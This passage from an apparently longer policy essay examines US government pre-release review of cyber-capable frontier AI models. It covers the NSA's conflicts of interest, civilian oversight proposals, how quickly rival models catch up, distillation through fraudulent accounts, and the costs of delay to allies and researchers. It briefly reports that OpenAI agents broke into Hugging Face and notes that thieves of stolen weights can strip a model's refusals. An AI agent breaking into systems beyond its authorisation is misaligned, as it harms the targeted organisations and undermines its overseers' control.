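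The NSA is not the only part of the government with mixed motives. The Pentagon has fought Anthropic in court since the company tried to limit military uses of its models, and Transformer suspects that the June directive was partly punishment. Conner gives a hypothetical example that nothing in the order would prevent: without public criteria, the White House could secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other.

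### The NSA or a civilian body

One argument for giving the NSA the strongest models is that, according to VandeHei, it is the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test them and to handle an unexpected crisis in encryption. Its staff also have the clearances to compare a model's results with secret intelligence. If a model finds a flaw in a common router, a civilian tester can rate how severe it is, but the NSA may know that a Chinese unit is already exploiting it.

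The software flaws that a government agency keeps secret could improve its tests of AI models, because no model has read about them during training. The agency could therefore measure better than any outsider whether a model finds the kind of flaw that top human experts found.

Other bodies can do at least some of the job. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which belongs to a civilian ministry, tested the old ones. Germany is planning an institute that would draw on its federal cyber security office and its network regulator, according to LawAI. None of these bodies has exploits of its own to protect, and they can tell the public what they find if their governments let them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that the White House reportedly directed CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments.

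Civilian control wouldn't solve every problem. The Commerce Department is civilian, and it issued the least explained order of the year. A civilian reviewer that depends on the NSA for technical advice might also accept whatever the NSA tells it. The leaked documents described the NSA weakening technical standards, which is a reason to give the reviewer enough experts of its own to check the NSA's advice.

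It would be better for the NSA to test models and advise, and for a civilian body to decide. IAPS recommended joint testing by CAISI, the NSA, CISA and the Energy Department. The current arrangement includes several agencies, but as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses, the order gives the NSA's director the final decision on which models it covers. The director also runs the operations that stand to lose exploits, so separating the staff under the director would not remove the director's own conflict of interest.

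Separate teams are still worth having. Reviewers should not work on espionage, and spies should not have access to the preview copy. Reviewers should report any flaw found during a review to the vendor, or at least to the equities board, before the model's release. The access logs that the framework reportedly requires would help enforce these rules, provided somebody outside the agency reads them. An inspector general with cleared technical staff could do so without publishing anything sensitive.

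De Mooy proposes several rules for the decision. Officials would publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, as they have long published export limits on encryption strength, but keep the tests classified. If the review period ran out, the company could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. The company would receive a written explanation and could appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Conner would also let judges review the decision and Congress override it.

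A default in favour of release would do most to limit self-interested delay, because the agency would have to justify every extra week. It would also be risky if a model turned out to be dangerous on day 29. A clear emergency power with a short time limit would address that risk, but Congress would have to grant it for it to survive a legal challenge. The government would lose almost nothing by publishing the figures De Mooy asks for. They would reveal neither flaws nor methods, and they would have settled whether VandeHei's account of rejected models is right.

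### How much time a restriction buys

Restricting a model keeps its abilities from outsiders only until somebody else builds or steals an equivalent. In spring 2026, IAPS put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones and predicted that they could match Mythos Preview by November or sooner. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in network attacks within about six months of Mythos 5's release.

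The Glasswing partners' head start was slightly longer than the public dates suggest. Mosk finds that their published flaws nearly doubled in March, a month before Anthropic announced the model, when the launch partners were already using it. They had about five months from then until GLM-5.3. Large vendors used that time well, while volunteer maintainers fell further behind. A longer head start would do little to help people who can't fix the flaws others have already found.

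The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. IAPS cites a British government assessment that models' cyber abilities double every four months, compared with every eight previously. A follower seven months behind would have about 55% of the leader's ability at the slower pace (2^(−7/8) ≈ 0.55), but only about 30% at the faster one. So the leading company may keep a real advantage even though each ability spreads within months. An agency that keeps exploits secret should worry about the spread, because it takes only one sufficiently good searcher to find its old flaws.

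These estimates compare models that people can use or test. A rival state may have access to unreleased models, so an agency should not count on more time than the estimates give.

Some developers shorten the lag through distillation, which means sending a strong model a very large number of questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Next Web reports Anthropic's figures as more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Moonshot's questions concentrated on areas including coding and reasoning by agents, both of which are useful for finding flaws.

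The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copies improved. Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public, so Z.ai probably didn't rely on copying it to build GLM-5.3. Z.ai also wasn't among the three laboratories Anthropic named. Distillation may well have narrowed the gap for Chinese models in general, but they would probably have kept improving without it.

Restrictions make it harder to copy a model by training on its outputs. A few hundred known partners are easier to watch than millions of accounts, and a model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier few exploits to learn from. Restrictions help much less against theft, because someone who steals the weights gets the full model at once and can remove its refusals. VandeHei reports that the laboratories secure and police themselves. If government reviewers store their own copies, thieves have another place to attack,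 and the NSA has already lost its EternalBlue exploit.

A model withheld from customers can still do harm. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents involved an unreleased model, according to Fortune. A review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

American rules do little to control open-weight models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. Even in the United States, Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. The government can therefore delay the best closed American models, but not the open ones that follow a few months later.

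### What the wait costs

The delay harms the companies and researchers without access. De Mooy reports that around 100 organisations had approved access in August and that no published rule explained how they had qualified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify. When Washington restored Mythos 5 in June, it approved American organisations first, and Glasswing's international partners had to wait.

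Allies benefit indirectly when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, because they run the same software, but those fixes don't protect products made by the allies' own companies. IAPS noted in April that Glasswing seemed to leave out Siemens, Schneider Electric and Rockwell, whose equipment controls factories and power stations. Siemens is German and Schneider is French, but American plants use their products too, so excluding foreign vendors also leaves American systems exposed. Anthropic added power and water companies in June without naming them, which may have narrowed this gap, although a company that runs a controller can't necessarily rewrite its software.

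Excluding an ally's testers would be especially damaging. Much of what the public knows about AI attacks on networks comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. This presumably required the company's help, so cooperation evidently continued after August. Conner writes that it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it did, the NSA's classified tests could become the main source of evidence, and outsiders would have nothing to compare them with. In India, where Reddy writes from in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the events of June have become part of a debate about relying on models that the US government can restrict.

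Independent researchers lose access because they are harder to vet than companies. An AI company can vet Microsoft with a contract, but checking thousands of individuals takes staff and time, and some of the best work under pseudonyms. When the Glasswing partners gained access to Mythos, outside researchers moved to software Mythos had not yet covered, where a good model would have helped them most. The obvious remedy is to create access tiers for vetted researchers. In June Anthropic was working on a standard way to give vetted users Mythos 5, but had no clear timetable.

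While a restriction holds, excluded vendors are not necessarily in greater danger from criminals, since most criminals lack the model too. The danger comes when the restriction ends, if a small vendor gets access on the same day as its attackers, without the months of preparation Microsoft will have had. Access should therefore widen in stages, reaching industrial suppliers, allied governments, open-source maintainers and vetted researchers well before the general public. Wider access would also require more staff to repair vulnerabilities, or the additional findings would only add to the backlog.

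A government that previews a model may use it to attack foreign vendors from the first day. A company in Munich or Seoul can't know whether the NSA is searching its products during the 30-day preview, and it can't search them itself with the same model. Allied governments therefore have a reason to ask for access at the same time as the NSA, and the NSA has a reason to resist.
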